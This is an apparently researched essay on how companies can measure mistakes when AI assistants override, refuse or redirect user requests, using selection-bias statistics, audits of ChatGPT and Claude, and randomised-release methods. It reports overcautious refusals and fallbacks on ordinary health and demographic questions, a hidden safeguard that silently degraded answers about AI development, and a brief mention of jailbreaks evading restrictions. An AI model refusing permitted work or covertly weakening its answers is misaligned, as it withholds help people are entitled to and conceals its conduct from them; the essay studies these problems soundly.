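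Vaccination surveys provide a test outside politics. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In April 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week estimated the national rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. By May, its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A survey with about 1,000 responses, which recruited its panel from a random sample of addresses, stayed close to the official figures.

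Weighting the data to match the population helps correct bias only if the weights account for its causes. A third survey, run by the Census Bureau, adjusted for age, sex, race and education, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. An assistant's owner who adjusted pooled data for users' age and country could easily have the same problem.

### The shopping assistant's log

In the running example, users regret 19,000 of the 950,000 purchases the assistant lets through. Suppose they would also have regretted 40% of the 50,000 it stops, or 20,000. If the assistant had let everything through, users would have regretted 39,000 purchases out of 1,000,000, a rate of 3.9%, compared with 2.0% in the log.

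With f = 0.95, the quantity factor √(0.05/0.95) is about 0.229. The standard deviation of regret is √(0.039 × 0.961), or about 0.194, and ρ is about −0.43. Multiplying the three gives −0.019, the gap between 2.0% and 3.9%. The effective sample size is 0.95/(0.05 × ρ²), or about 104 using the unrounded ρ. The average of 950,000 recorded purchases therefore estimates the overall regret rate about as accurately as the average of 104 purchases chosen at random.

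Having ten times as many users under the same policy would leave f, ρ, σ and the figure of 104 unchanged. Only the apparent precision would increase. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 1.97% to 2.03% for the original log and 1.99% to 2.01% for the larger one, and neither interval contains the true rate.

The effective sample size depends heavily on what the company doesn't know:

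| Share of stopped purchases that users would have regretted | Overall regret rate if everything went through | Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 2.4% | −0.11 | 1,464 |
| 40% | 3.9% | −0.43 | 104 |
| 80% | 5.9% | −0.72 | 37 |

The log is perfectly representative only in the first row, where the assistant's score doesn't predict regret and the assistant is in effect stopping purchases at random. As the policy gets better at picking out purchases that users would regret, the log becomes a worse guide to what would happen without the policy.

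The company can't tell which row it is in. As Meng points out, a sample contains no direct information about its own ρ, because every case in it was recorded. Researchers could calculate ρ for polls and vaccination surveys only because votes and doses were counted later. Chooi used the correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 percentage points to 5. An assistant's owner gets no later count of how the stopped purchases would have turned out.

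The effective sample size of 104 applies to the log's average as an estimate of the overall regret rate. An analyst can do better by reporting bounds. Because the log records 95% of cases, the analyst can be certain that the overall rate lies between 1.9% and 6.9%, as an earlier section showed. A random sample of 104 purchases would typically leave a wider range, of nearly 4 percentage points on either side of its estimate.

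That advantage does not apply to the overrides. For the 50,000 stopped purchases, f is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and Meng describes the error as infinite when no data are recorded. A random sample of 104 attempted purchases, all allowed to go through, would include about five that the policy would have stopped. Five outcomes are very weak evidence about the policy, but they are more than the log of 950,000 purchases provides, since it has no outcomes for purchases the policy would have stopped.

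Real logs are usually worse than the one in this example, which assumes that the company knows which buyers regretted their purchases. If the company relied on the 1% of users who leave a rating, it would have the same coverage as the 2016 polls, and it would still have no data above the threshold.

### What a pooled rate hides

Suppose that the company somehow learned that exactly 40% of its overrides were justified. That single figure could still describe very different policies. The overrides might be justified 40% of the time for every kind of user, or they might divide like this:

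| Group | Purchases stopped | Useful overrides | Wrongful overrides | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Second | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Both | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40% |

The second group might be small shopkeepers who order stock late at night and whose purchases the model wrongly classifies as impulsive. If a wrongful override is as bad as a missed one, the overrides in the first group do as much good as harm, and all the net harm comes from the second. The company could remove that harm by exempting the shopkeepers, without allowing any purchase that a user would have regretted. If it saw only the pooled 40%, it might instead loosen the policy for everyone. Adding more users wouldn't reveal the problem, because ten times as many in the same proportions would still give 40%.

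Pooling can also hide differences in how often an assistant overrides people from different groups. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six older models that interpret images refused questions about people of different ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. Its average over the five groups, 40%, doesn't show this gap. Phi-3.5-Vision had a gap of about 16 points between Asian and Middle Eastern people, while the other four models hardly ever refused.

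A company with millions of users can measure such gaps in override rates precisely if it knows which group each user or request belongs to, but a gap doesn't show that the extra overrides were wrong. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models treat requests about different demographic groups, warns that raw refusal rates can mislead because some groups appear more often in the harmful test prompts and others in the harmless ones. It also found that naming a group could by itself trigger a refusal of a harmless request. Researchers can separate these explanations because they know which test prompts are harmless. To do the same with a log of real purchases, the company would need to know how the stopped purchases would have turned out.

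Automatic checks for bias may count overrides in the assistant's favour. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested several such tools on confirmed refusals. A widely used toxicity classifier flagged none of them. Of the two language models that could usefully tell biased answers from unbiased ones, one flagged 9% to 14% of the refusals and the other at most 2%. Both passed the rest because a refusal contains nothing offensive. An audit that relies on such tools can therefore report that a model is less biased against the group it refuses more often.

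### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Purchases have fairly clear outcomes, but most conversations with an assistant don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best illustration of what researchers can learn from pooled conversations. The team searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential".

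To protect privacy, language models did the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as expressions of regret.
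3. The model summarised the behaviour in the relevant conversations.
4. The researchers grouped similar summaries and read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations.

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations that people rated as moderate or severe.

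Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs that users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Those who showed signs of acting against their values included people who sent a message Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then told Claude they regretted it.

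These rates also vary widely by topic, which an overall average doesn't reflect. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential.

The study can detect regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and regrets it days later may never tell Claude, or may do so in a new conversation that the researchers can't connect to the first. Many users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret because they still held them. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their rates of actual harm as a likely lower bound.

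The 95% confidence interval for the rate of users acting against their values runs from 0.016% to 0.021%. It is narrow because the sample is large, but it accounts only for random sampling error. If only one in ten users who regretted acting on Claude's help said so in the same conversation, the true rate would be about 0.18%. Analysing ten times as many conversations would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred near 0.018%.

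Sharma and colleagues studied help that Claude gave, so their evidence bears mainly on missed overrides. The same method would work much less well for wrongful ones. A user who sends a bad message can regret it after seeing how the other person reacts, but a user whose assistant refuses to write a message never learns whether it would have repaired the friendship, and so has nothing definite to regret.

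Ratings don't fill this gap either. The researchers examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs up more often than average, as were those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The rate was below average only where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and signs of those harms often included regret. Users seem to mark an interaction down for harm only if they notice the harm.

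Pooled ratings can also make a careful assistant look worse. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people whose assistant occasionally refused and explained why were slightly less satisfied overall than people whose assistant never refused, even though some of its answers were false. They also rated the answers they did receive as no more accurate than those from the assistant that never refused.

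### What scale is good for

Scale helps most with rare outcomes that the log records. An adviser who had 1,000 conversations would probably never see a harm that occurs in 0.018% of conversations, while a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 270 cases. That is enough to find what the cases have in common and design a safeguard. The argument for pooled data is therefore largely right about missed overrides.

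A large, biased dataset can also measure changes and differences well. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, made this point in defence of the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They had designed it to detect local rises in illness quickly. A survey that is always 10 points too high can still show a 2-point rise in the true figure. They also objected to judging a survey by one effective sample size. In late March 2021, when the survey's ranking of American states by vaccination rate was close to its least accurate, a random sample would still have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well.

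Bradley and colleagues replied in effect that the survey's bias wasn't constant, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Later work suggests that both sides had a point. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) calculated how large a random sample would need to be to match the accuracy of the survey's 250,000 weekly responses. The answer was about 15 people for the national vaccination rate, about 2,000 for the difference between women and men, and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, which is still only about 4% of the original sample.

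A company that owns an assistant could use pooled data in the same way, to notice that buyers of a certain brand of headphones have started to regret their purchases. The comparison becomes unreliable when the override policy changes, because the company then sees a different set of outcomes. Suppose the company raises its threshold and lets through another 10,000 purchases, of which users regret 4,000. The regret rate in the log rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, even if users' preferences have not changed. Comparing groups has a similar weakness, since the assistant may stop a larger share of one group's purchases than of another's.

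Scale also lets the company experiment on a small share of its overrides. If it let through a random 1% of the purchases it now stops, it would observe 500 outcomes and could estimate the share of justified overrides to within about 4 percentage points. With ten times as many users, it could get 500 outcomes by letting through only 0.1%. An adviser who dissuades 50 clients a year would need ten years to have 500 such cases, and would have to let every one of those clients go ahead.

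Finally, having many users makes it possible to compare assistants with different policies. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless requests when their prompts included a persona, such as someone of a particular race, gender or religion. The persona affected how often they refused, but the choice of model mattered more. One assistant may therefore fulfill a request that another overrides.

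Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could measure the same things, and they call for randomised trials and comparisons across models. But they expect different models to attract different users, so the earlier caution about comparing rival assistants applies here too. Collecting data from more users of each model wouldn't remove this problem.

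## Which mistakes come to light through complaints, appeals and outside tests?

Besides usage logs, a company can learn about override mistakes from users who complain, appeal or try again, from reviewers who read samples of conversations, and from outside groups that run tests. The most serious mistakes these sources document are usually missed overrides.

### Errors with and without a victim

An assistant's failure to step in may harm a particular person, whose family can show the conversation to a court or a journalist. When the assistant steps in wrongly, the user can usually complain only of inconvenience, because nobody knows where the refused answer would have led. A patient who becomes seriously ill after an assistant refuses to explain a warning sign can complain of more than inconvenience, but will still find it hard to prove that the explanation would have helped.

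Suppose that one in 1,000 of our shopping assistant's missed overrides ruins somebody's finances. Its 19,000 missed overrides then produce 19 documented disasters. The company responds by lowering its threshold, which stops another 10,000 purchases, of which users would have regretted 3,000. Disasters fall from 19 to about 16, and the company can show this to a regulator. It has also stopped 7,000 purchases that users would have been glad they made, but it can't identify any of them. The company therefore sees only the benefit of the change, which might still be worthwhile overall if the disasters are bad enough.

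OpenAI's recent history fits this pattern. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. In August 2025, OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, that pushed back more against delusional thinking. In September, it introduced parental controls and began moving emotional conversations to other models. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes that in January 2026 the company began predicting which users were under 18, after facing seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

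The order of events doesn't prove that publicity or lawsuits caused these changes, and the changes may well have been right. But OpenAI's rule clearly favours overriding in doubtful cases, because it applies the more restrictive version of ChatGPT when the company isn't confident about someone's age. The adults who lose something as a result are much harder to count than the people in the Times investigation.

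### Tests that look for missed alerts

Outside tests can add to the pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17, and extended its parental alerts to cover eating disorders. Alerts carry the same two risks as overrides, acting needlessly and failing to act, but they aren't overrides because the teenager still gets an answer.

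The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media released on 7 October 2026. Testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers who were suicidal, harming themselves or struggling with an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert. In the institute's wider, weeks-long tests, the testers received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

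*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute checked and found that some links were less than three hours old and others were older. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that the older links had produced no alerts either (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The test shows that ChatGPT can fail to alert a parent after an explicit disclosure, but we can't tell how often it does without knowing how many accounts were in each group.

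Every conversation in this test was about a crisis, so a system that sent alerts about every teenager would have passed. The institute's wider tests also covered needless interventions. Psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT failed to give a resource for 26% of the 201 prompts that called for one. It also gave one for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the 30 called for it. Fried and NPR reported the missed alerts, but neither mentioned the needless referrals.

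The institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can make the product safe. That would in effect override every request a teenager makes, including requests for the crisis advice that the institute's own clinical reviewers often judged sound. The tests can't show what teenagers would do without ChatGPT.

### Safety routing and the users who objected

Users who dislike overrides push companies in the other direction. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a "safety routing system" that could switch conversations touching on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. Nick Turley said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that the system judged each message separately and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

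Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying subscribers were furious. They had chosen one model but were getting another, they couldn't turn off the system that switched models, and it wasn't clear when a switch had happened. One complained of "silent overrides".

These complaints are good evidence that users wanted to choose their own model, but weak evidence that the replacement gave worse answers, because users who saw its reply didn't see what the original model would have written. The complaints also come only from people who noticed the switch. Users who found the new reply helpful had little reason to post about it, and users in serious distress may not have been in a state to do so.

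OpenAI soon promised adults more freedom and planned to allow them erotic content. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to help users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", according to Fortune (2025). Money was also at stake, and a second Fortune article (2025) noted that other companies had already tried to profit from sexualised AI.

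OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed its plan for an erotic mode, partly because some users had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The company postponed the plan indefinitely in March 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported. Competition can therefore offset the pressure from lawsuits, but it doesn't make the threshold more accurate, because people may dislike an override that was right.

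### Age prediction and the users who verify

The plan to give adults more freedom depended on knowing who was an adult. OpenAI's age prediction model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what they talk about. If it classifies the user as probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. A wrongly classified adult can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company.

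Each successful appeal shows that the model was wrong about a user's age, but adults wrongly placed in the teen version may not appeal. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that people can keep using that version without verifying their age. Some adults may never ask for anything it restricts, and others object to the check itself. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quoted a user who would rather cancel their subscription than provide a selfie.

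Suppose the model moves 1,000 accounts into the teen version. The owners of 200 accounts verify their ages, and 190 of them are adults. The model was wrong about 95% of the verified accounts, but its error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, depending on how many of the other 800 belong to adults.

Appeals can expose cases where ChatGPT wrongly restricts an adult, but not cases where it mistakes a minor for an adult. A 15-year-old whom the model takes for an adult has no reason to object, and ChatGPT doesn't offer the verification option in the settings of accounts it treats as adult.

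The best-known figure for minors the model missed is 12%, from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. The Decoder wrote that the system had misidentified roughly 12% of minors as adults "at times", and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* described this as the rate "at one point". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* left out that qualification, which makes the figure look like an ongoing error rate. Neither The Decoder nor Keegan explained how OpenAI knew the users' true ages. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

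The 12% is also a share of minors, not of all the accounts that ChatGPT treats as adult. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, 12 million minors would be using the adult version. If there were also 900 million adult users, those minors would make up about 1.3% of the accounts in the adult version. The figure also doesn't show how many adults ended up in the teen version. If the model misjudged 1% of 900 million adults, it would restrict 9 million people by mistake.

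The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction by registering several accounts with an age of 19. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13. According to Fried, OpenAI replied that the model relies on several signals by design and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some weaker protections. The test shows that a child who gives a false age could use the adult version for a week, but it may have been too short to show that age prediction doesn't work.

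OpenAI could in principle check the age of any account holder, because a person's age is the same whatever ChatGPT decides. But even if it knew everyone's age, it wouldn't know whether the restrictions did any good, since that depends on what would have happened without them. A 17-year-old the model correctly identifies might lose useful help with a short story about a war, while an adult it misidentifies might lose nothing.

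### Claude Fable 5

The overrides in Claude Fable 5 are mainly meant to protect people other than the user. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests in certain areas. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. The same happened with apparent attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Claude notified the user each time.

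Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first. It believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifiers couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely enough. The alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

An outside test soon showed how broad the block was. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 within days of its launch. Of these, 243 (48.6%) fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 broke off partway through answering another 21 and fully answered only 236. The fallback rate was 89% for questions about cancer and 26% for questions about mental health. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" triggered a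 fallback, but the same question about high blood pressure did not.

The study is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because that figure covers sessions of every kind and the study covers individual questions on one subject. If one session in 20 consisted of a single health question like those in the study, such sessions would add only about 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate.

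The study also doesn't show that 243 users would have been worse off. Adiniaev and colleagues called the fallbacks "benign" in the abstract of an earlier version, but they caution in the published version that nobody had independently judged whether the questions were harmless. They also didn't record Opus 4.8's answers, and it may have answered many of the questions well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered 218 of the 243, which suggests that most were ordinary questions. But that doesn't settle whether a much more capable model should answer them, since Anthropic was worried about what the extra capability could add.

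Fable 5 also had the hidden safeguard described earlier, which weakened some answers about AI development. Anthropic explained its reasoning in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with "very few false positives".

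Users' complaints could not have tested that claim, because the people affected didn't know that anything had happened. Goldman reported that the protest began when people found a paragraph in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety. Within about a day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by adding a notice, which was much easier than retraining its biology classifier. The critics included well-known AI researchers with large audiences, whose own work was affected by the safeguard. People who ask a chatbot whether they will survive cancer are less likely to be heard.

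Evidence of a missed override had a more drastic effect. Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the company turned the model off for everyone in response. According to Anthropic, officials had cited a possible jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked only in narrow circumstances. The order did not require proof that the jailbreak had hurt anyone. Keegan also relayed a report that researchers at Amazon had evaded some of the restrictions.

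Anthropic later restored access, and in August 2026 it introduced a new biology classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms and test results should now usually get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Opus 5.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse

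Reports about Fable 5 involve three different measures of how an override policy performs. Each requires more information than the one before it.

| Measure | What is known for Fable 5 | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy fires | Under 5% of sessions at launch, and 48.6% of 500 health questions | A count of overrides |
| How often it fires on content outside its rule | Lower for biology, distillation and AI development than for other categories, as of September 2026 | Someone to compare the overridden requests with the rule |
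| How often it leaves users worse off | Unknown | What would have happened without the override |

Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, which is the second measure. But it also uses the term for harmless requests that its classifiers block by design, as part of a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably benign. Adiniaev and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that this margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A fallback on a question about cold sores could therefore be a classifier error or the intended result of the policy, depending on whether the margin counts as part of the rule.

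An override outside the rule may do the user no harm if the weaker model answers just as well. But an override within the rule could seriously set back a vaccine researcher if no other model is good enough to help. If the research would have endangered nobody, that override is wrongful even by a standard that counts harm to third parties. The policy might still be worth having if it can't distinguish the researcher from someone building a weapon.

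The 85% reduction is in how often the policy triggers a fallback. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, and 100 of them left users worse off. As many as 100 of the 150 that remain could still be harmful if the update exempted only health questions that the weaker model had already answered well, and still sent every researcher who needed the stronger model to the weaker one. The number of wrongful overrides would then be unchanged. The update may well have done much better, but a count of fallbacks can't show whether it did.

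### Who is missing from each signal

Companies can combine several kinds of feedback, but each one leaves out people whose experience matters.

| Signal | Who or what it covers | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Users who noticed an override and minded enough to write | Users who didn't notice, gave up or left, and third parties |
| Appeals | Users who could prove their case and thought it worth the trouble | People who lack the right documents or won't share them, and people the policy wrongly let through |
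| Retries | Users who persisted in the same product | Users who accepted the first response, asked elsewhere or had stopped asking |
| Opt-outs | Users who found a setting and changed it | Users who never found it, or had no such setting |
| Reviewers' labels | The requests in the sample | The user's circumstances, and what happened afterwards |
| Outside tests | Prompts that the testers chose | Real users, with their own histories and needs |

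Even the cases that do appear in these data can be hard to interpret. Anthropic tells users that editing a blocked message often helps, but if the reworded message gets through, that doesn't show the first block was a mistake. The user's own words may not have caused the block, because the classifiers also read files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, which gives honest users a reason not to try again.

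Users can turn off Fable 5's automatic switching to a fallback model, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of going through. Their choice therefore shows whether they want the substitute model, but not whether they think the block was right.

Appeals are especially hard to interpret when a policy protects third parties, because an attacker has as much reason to appeal as a researcher does. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If it granted every plausible appeal and counted each as a wrongful override, its error count would include some overrides that had correctly stopped attackers.

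Reviewers don't depend on users to come forward, since a company can give them a random sample of its overrides. They can judge fairly well whether a request fell outside the rule. But their agreement is informative only about the question they answered. In the study of health questions, two reviewers agreed in 474 of 500 cases on whether a question had gone to the fallback model. This doesn't show whether the questions should have gone there, so it isn't strong support for the study's findings about overrides.

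Outside testers could in principle measure how much a fallback lowers the quality of answers by giving both models the same question and comparing the results. But when a question triggers the fallback, they see only the weaker model's answer, not the one the stronger model would have given. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

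## What would letting some overridden requests through show, and is it permissible?

In randomised release, the assistant lets through a small random share of the requests its policy would have overridden. This directly shows how those requests turn out, which complaints, appeals and outside tests don't. Lenders and payment companies have done something similar for years. However, some of the people whose requests go through will be worse off as a result.

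### How randomised release works

Our invented shopping assistant stops 50,000 of 1,000,000 attempted purchases. To release 1% of them at random, its owner would do the following:

1. Have the assistant score every attempt as usual and let through everything below the threshold.
2. Give each attempt above the threshold a 1% chance of going through.
3. Record the score, the chance of release, what the policy would have done and what the assistant did.
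4. Wait until buyers have had time to regret their purchases, then ask everyone whose purchase went through by chance.

About 500 purchases go through. Suppose buyers regret 200 of them. The company can then estimate that 40% of its overrides were useful, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or about 4 percentage points. The estimated number of wrongful overrides is therefore about 30,000, give or take 2,100, whereas the ordinary log, however large, was consistent with any number from 0 to 50,000. The whole estimated range is above the break-even point of 25,000, so if the two kinds of error are equally bad, the policy is worse than letting everything through.

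Letting these requests through adds 200 regretted purchases to the 19,000 that happen anyway, an increase of about 1%. Another 300 users get something they are glad to have.

In a real product, randomised release would also reveal users' intended choices. The running example leaves this out by assuming that users complete every purchase the assistant lets through. If 100 of the 500 users abandoned their baskets instead, the company would learn that about a fifth of its overrides were needless.

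The lottery must give the same result when a user tries again. If every attempt had a fresh 1% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through, and the released purchases would come disproportionately from the most persistent users. The payments company Stripe faced this problem because thieves may try a stolen card ten times in a row. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a whole payment session instead of a single payment.

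The company also has to find out what happened to nearly everyone whose request it let through. If only 300 of the 500 buyers reply and 120 of them regret their purchases, the regret rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. This is a smaller version of the selective labels problem, because the company sees outcomes only for the buyers who choose to reply.

### Releasing fewer of the riskiest requests

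Manapat explains the simplest version with invented numbers. A model flags 100,000 payments as probable fraud, and the company lets a random 5% through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent and 20,000 were legitimate. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the model's threshold and went through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

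Releasing a flat 5% wastes money, however, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the chance of release as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. He imagines a risk team with a monthly budget of $10,000 for fraud it deliberately lets through, and suggests spending most of it near the threshold, where the company is least certain which payments are fraudulent.

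The company then weights each outcome by one divided by its chance of release, as in inverse propensity weighting. The shopping assistant's owner might divide its 500 releases like this:

| Risk score | Purchases above the threshold | Chance of release | Released | Regretted | Weight | Estimated regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 30,000 | 1 in 80 | 375 | 135 | 80 | 10,800 |
| 60% to 80% | 15,000 | 1 in 150 | 100 | 44 | 150 | 6,600 |
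| Over 80% | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 25 | 13 | 200 | 2,600 |
| All | 50,000 | | 500 | 192 | | 20,000 |

The estimate is still 40%, but the releases cause 192 regrets instead of 200, and the margin of error grows from 4.3 to 4.6 points. The results also show that the scores are badly overconfident, since users regretted only about half of the purchases that scored over 80%.

That last figure rests on 25 purchases, so its margin of error is about 20 points, and a single extra regret would add 200 to the estimate. Stripe had a more extreme version of this problem. When it first tried to track the model's accuracy over a moving 90-day period, the figures jumped around because one released payment could have a weight of 10,000. Releasing few of the highest-scoring requests saves money but makes the estimates less reliable, and a serious flaw in those scores is hard to detect without such releases.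 A company whose overrides prevent only minor harms may therefore want to release more high-scoring requests than Manapat's budget would suggest.

The company can test many policies with one set of releases. An ordinary experiment compares only the two or three versions the company chose to run, but the company can use the weighted data to evaluate any threshold. In the table, for example, it could calculate without another experiment that raising the threshold to 60% would remove 19,200 wrongful overrides and add 10,800 missed overrides.

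### What exploring costs

Computer scientists have studied the mistakes involved in such exploration since Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, considered a learner who gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The name comes from an example, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), of learning to recognise bad apples in a packing plant. The learner looks at each apple and either tastes or discards it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind. Letting a request through corresponds to tasting an apple, so tasting a rotten apple corresponds to a missed override, and discarding a good one to a wrongful override.

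Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main early result. Take an algorithm that would make at most M₊ missed overrides and M₋ wrongful ones if it saw every outcome. A randomised version that sees only the outcomes of accepted cases will make, on average over T cases, at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes. The second term balances two costs. Suppose the learner accepts each case it would otherwise reject with probability p. It then accepts at most about pT cases that it should have rejected. It also takes an average of 1/p wrongful rejections to discover each of the algorithm's M₋ errors, which costs M₋/p in total. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and it then equals 2√(T × M₋).

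Suppose M₊ and M₋ are both 10. With full feedback, the algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, however many cases it sees. With one-sided feedback, the limit is about 6,300 mistakes in a million cases, at a release rate of 0.3%. In 100 million cases, the limit rises tenfold to about 63,000, but the rate per case falls to a tenth of what it was. With more users, exploration therefore leads to fewer mistakes per user, but only if the company explores at all.

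This result assumes that some rule separates good cases from bad ones perfectly, which is unrealistic for regret. Helmbold and colleagues left open what happens when outcomes are noisy. Raman and colleagues showed that, in learnable problems, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule still grows roughly with √T.

They also showed that the lack of feedback matters more for some problems than for others. If a learner knows that exactly one kind of request is bad, it can accept everything until something goes wrong and then make no more mistakes. If exactly one kind is good, it has to keep trying kinds it expects to be bad, and its mistakes grow with √T. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough to learn the rule in either case. An assistant that starts out permissive therefore makes fewer mistakes while learning than one that starts out strict. But they counted all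 mistakes equally, so their result doesn't justify a permissive start where a single bad outcome could be a disaster.

A later paper, *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proves that the lottery isn't strictly necessary, because a learner can manage without randomness if it accepts slightly more mistakes in the worst case. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the cases, as an employer can when deciding whom to interview. This makes some noise-free problems much easier, but with noisy outcomes the number of extra mistakes still grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of cases. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* tests its methods on systems that choose between cheaper and more expensive language models, a decision similar to a fallback.

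### Lenders that accepted rejected applicants

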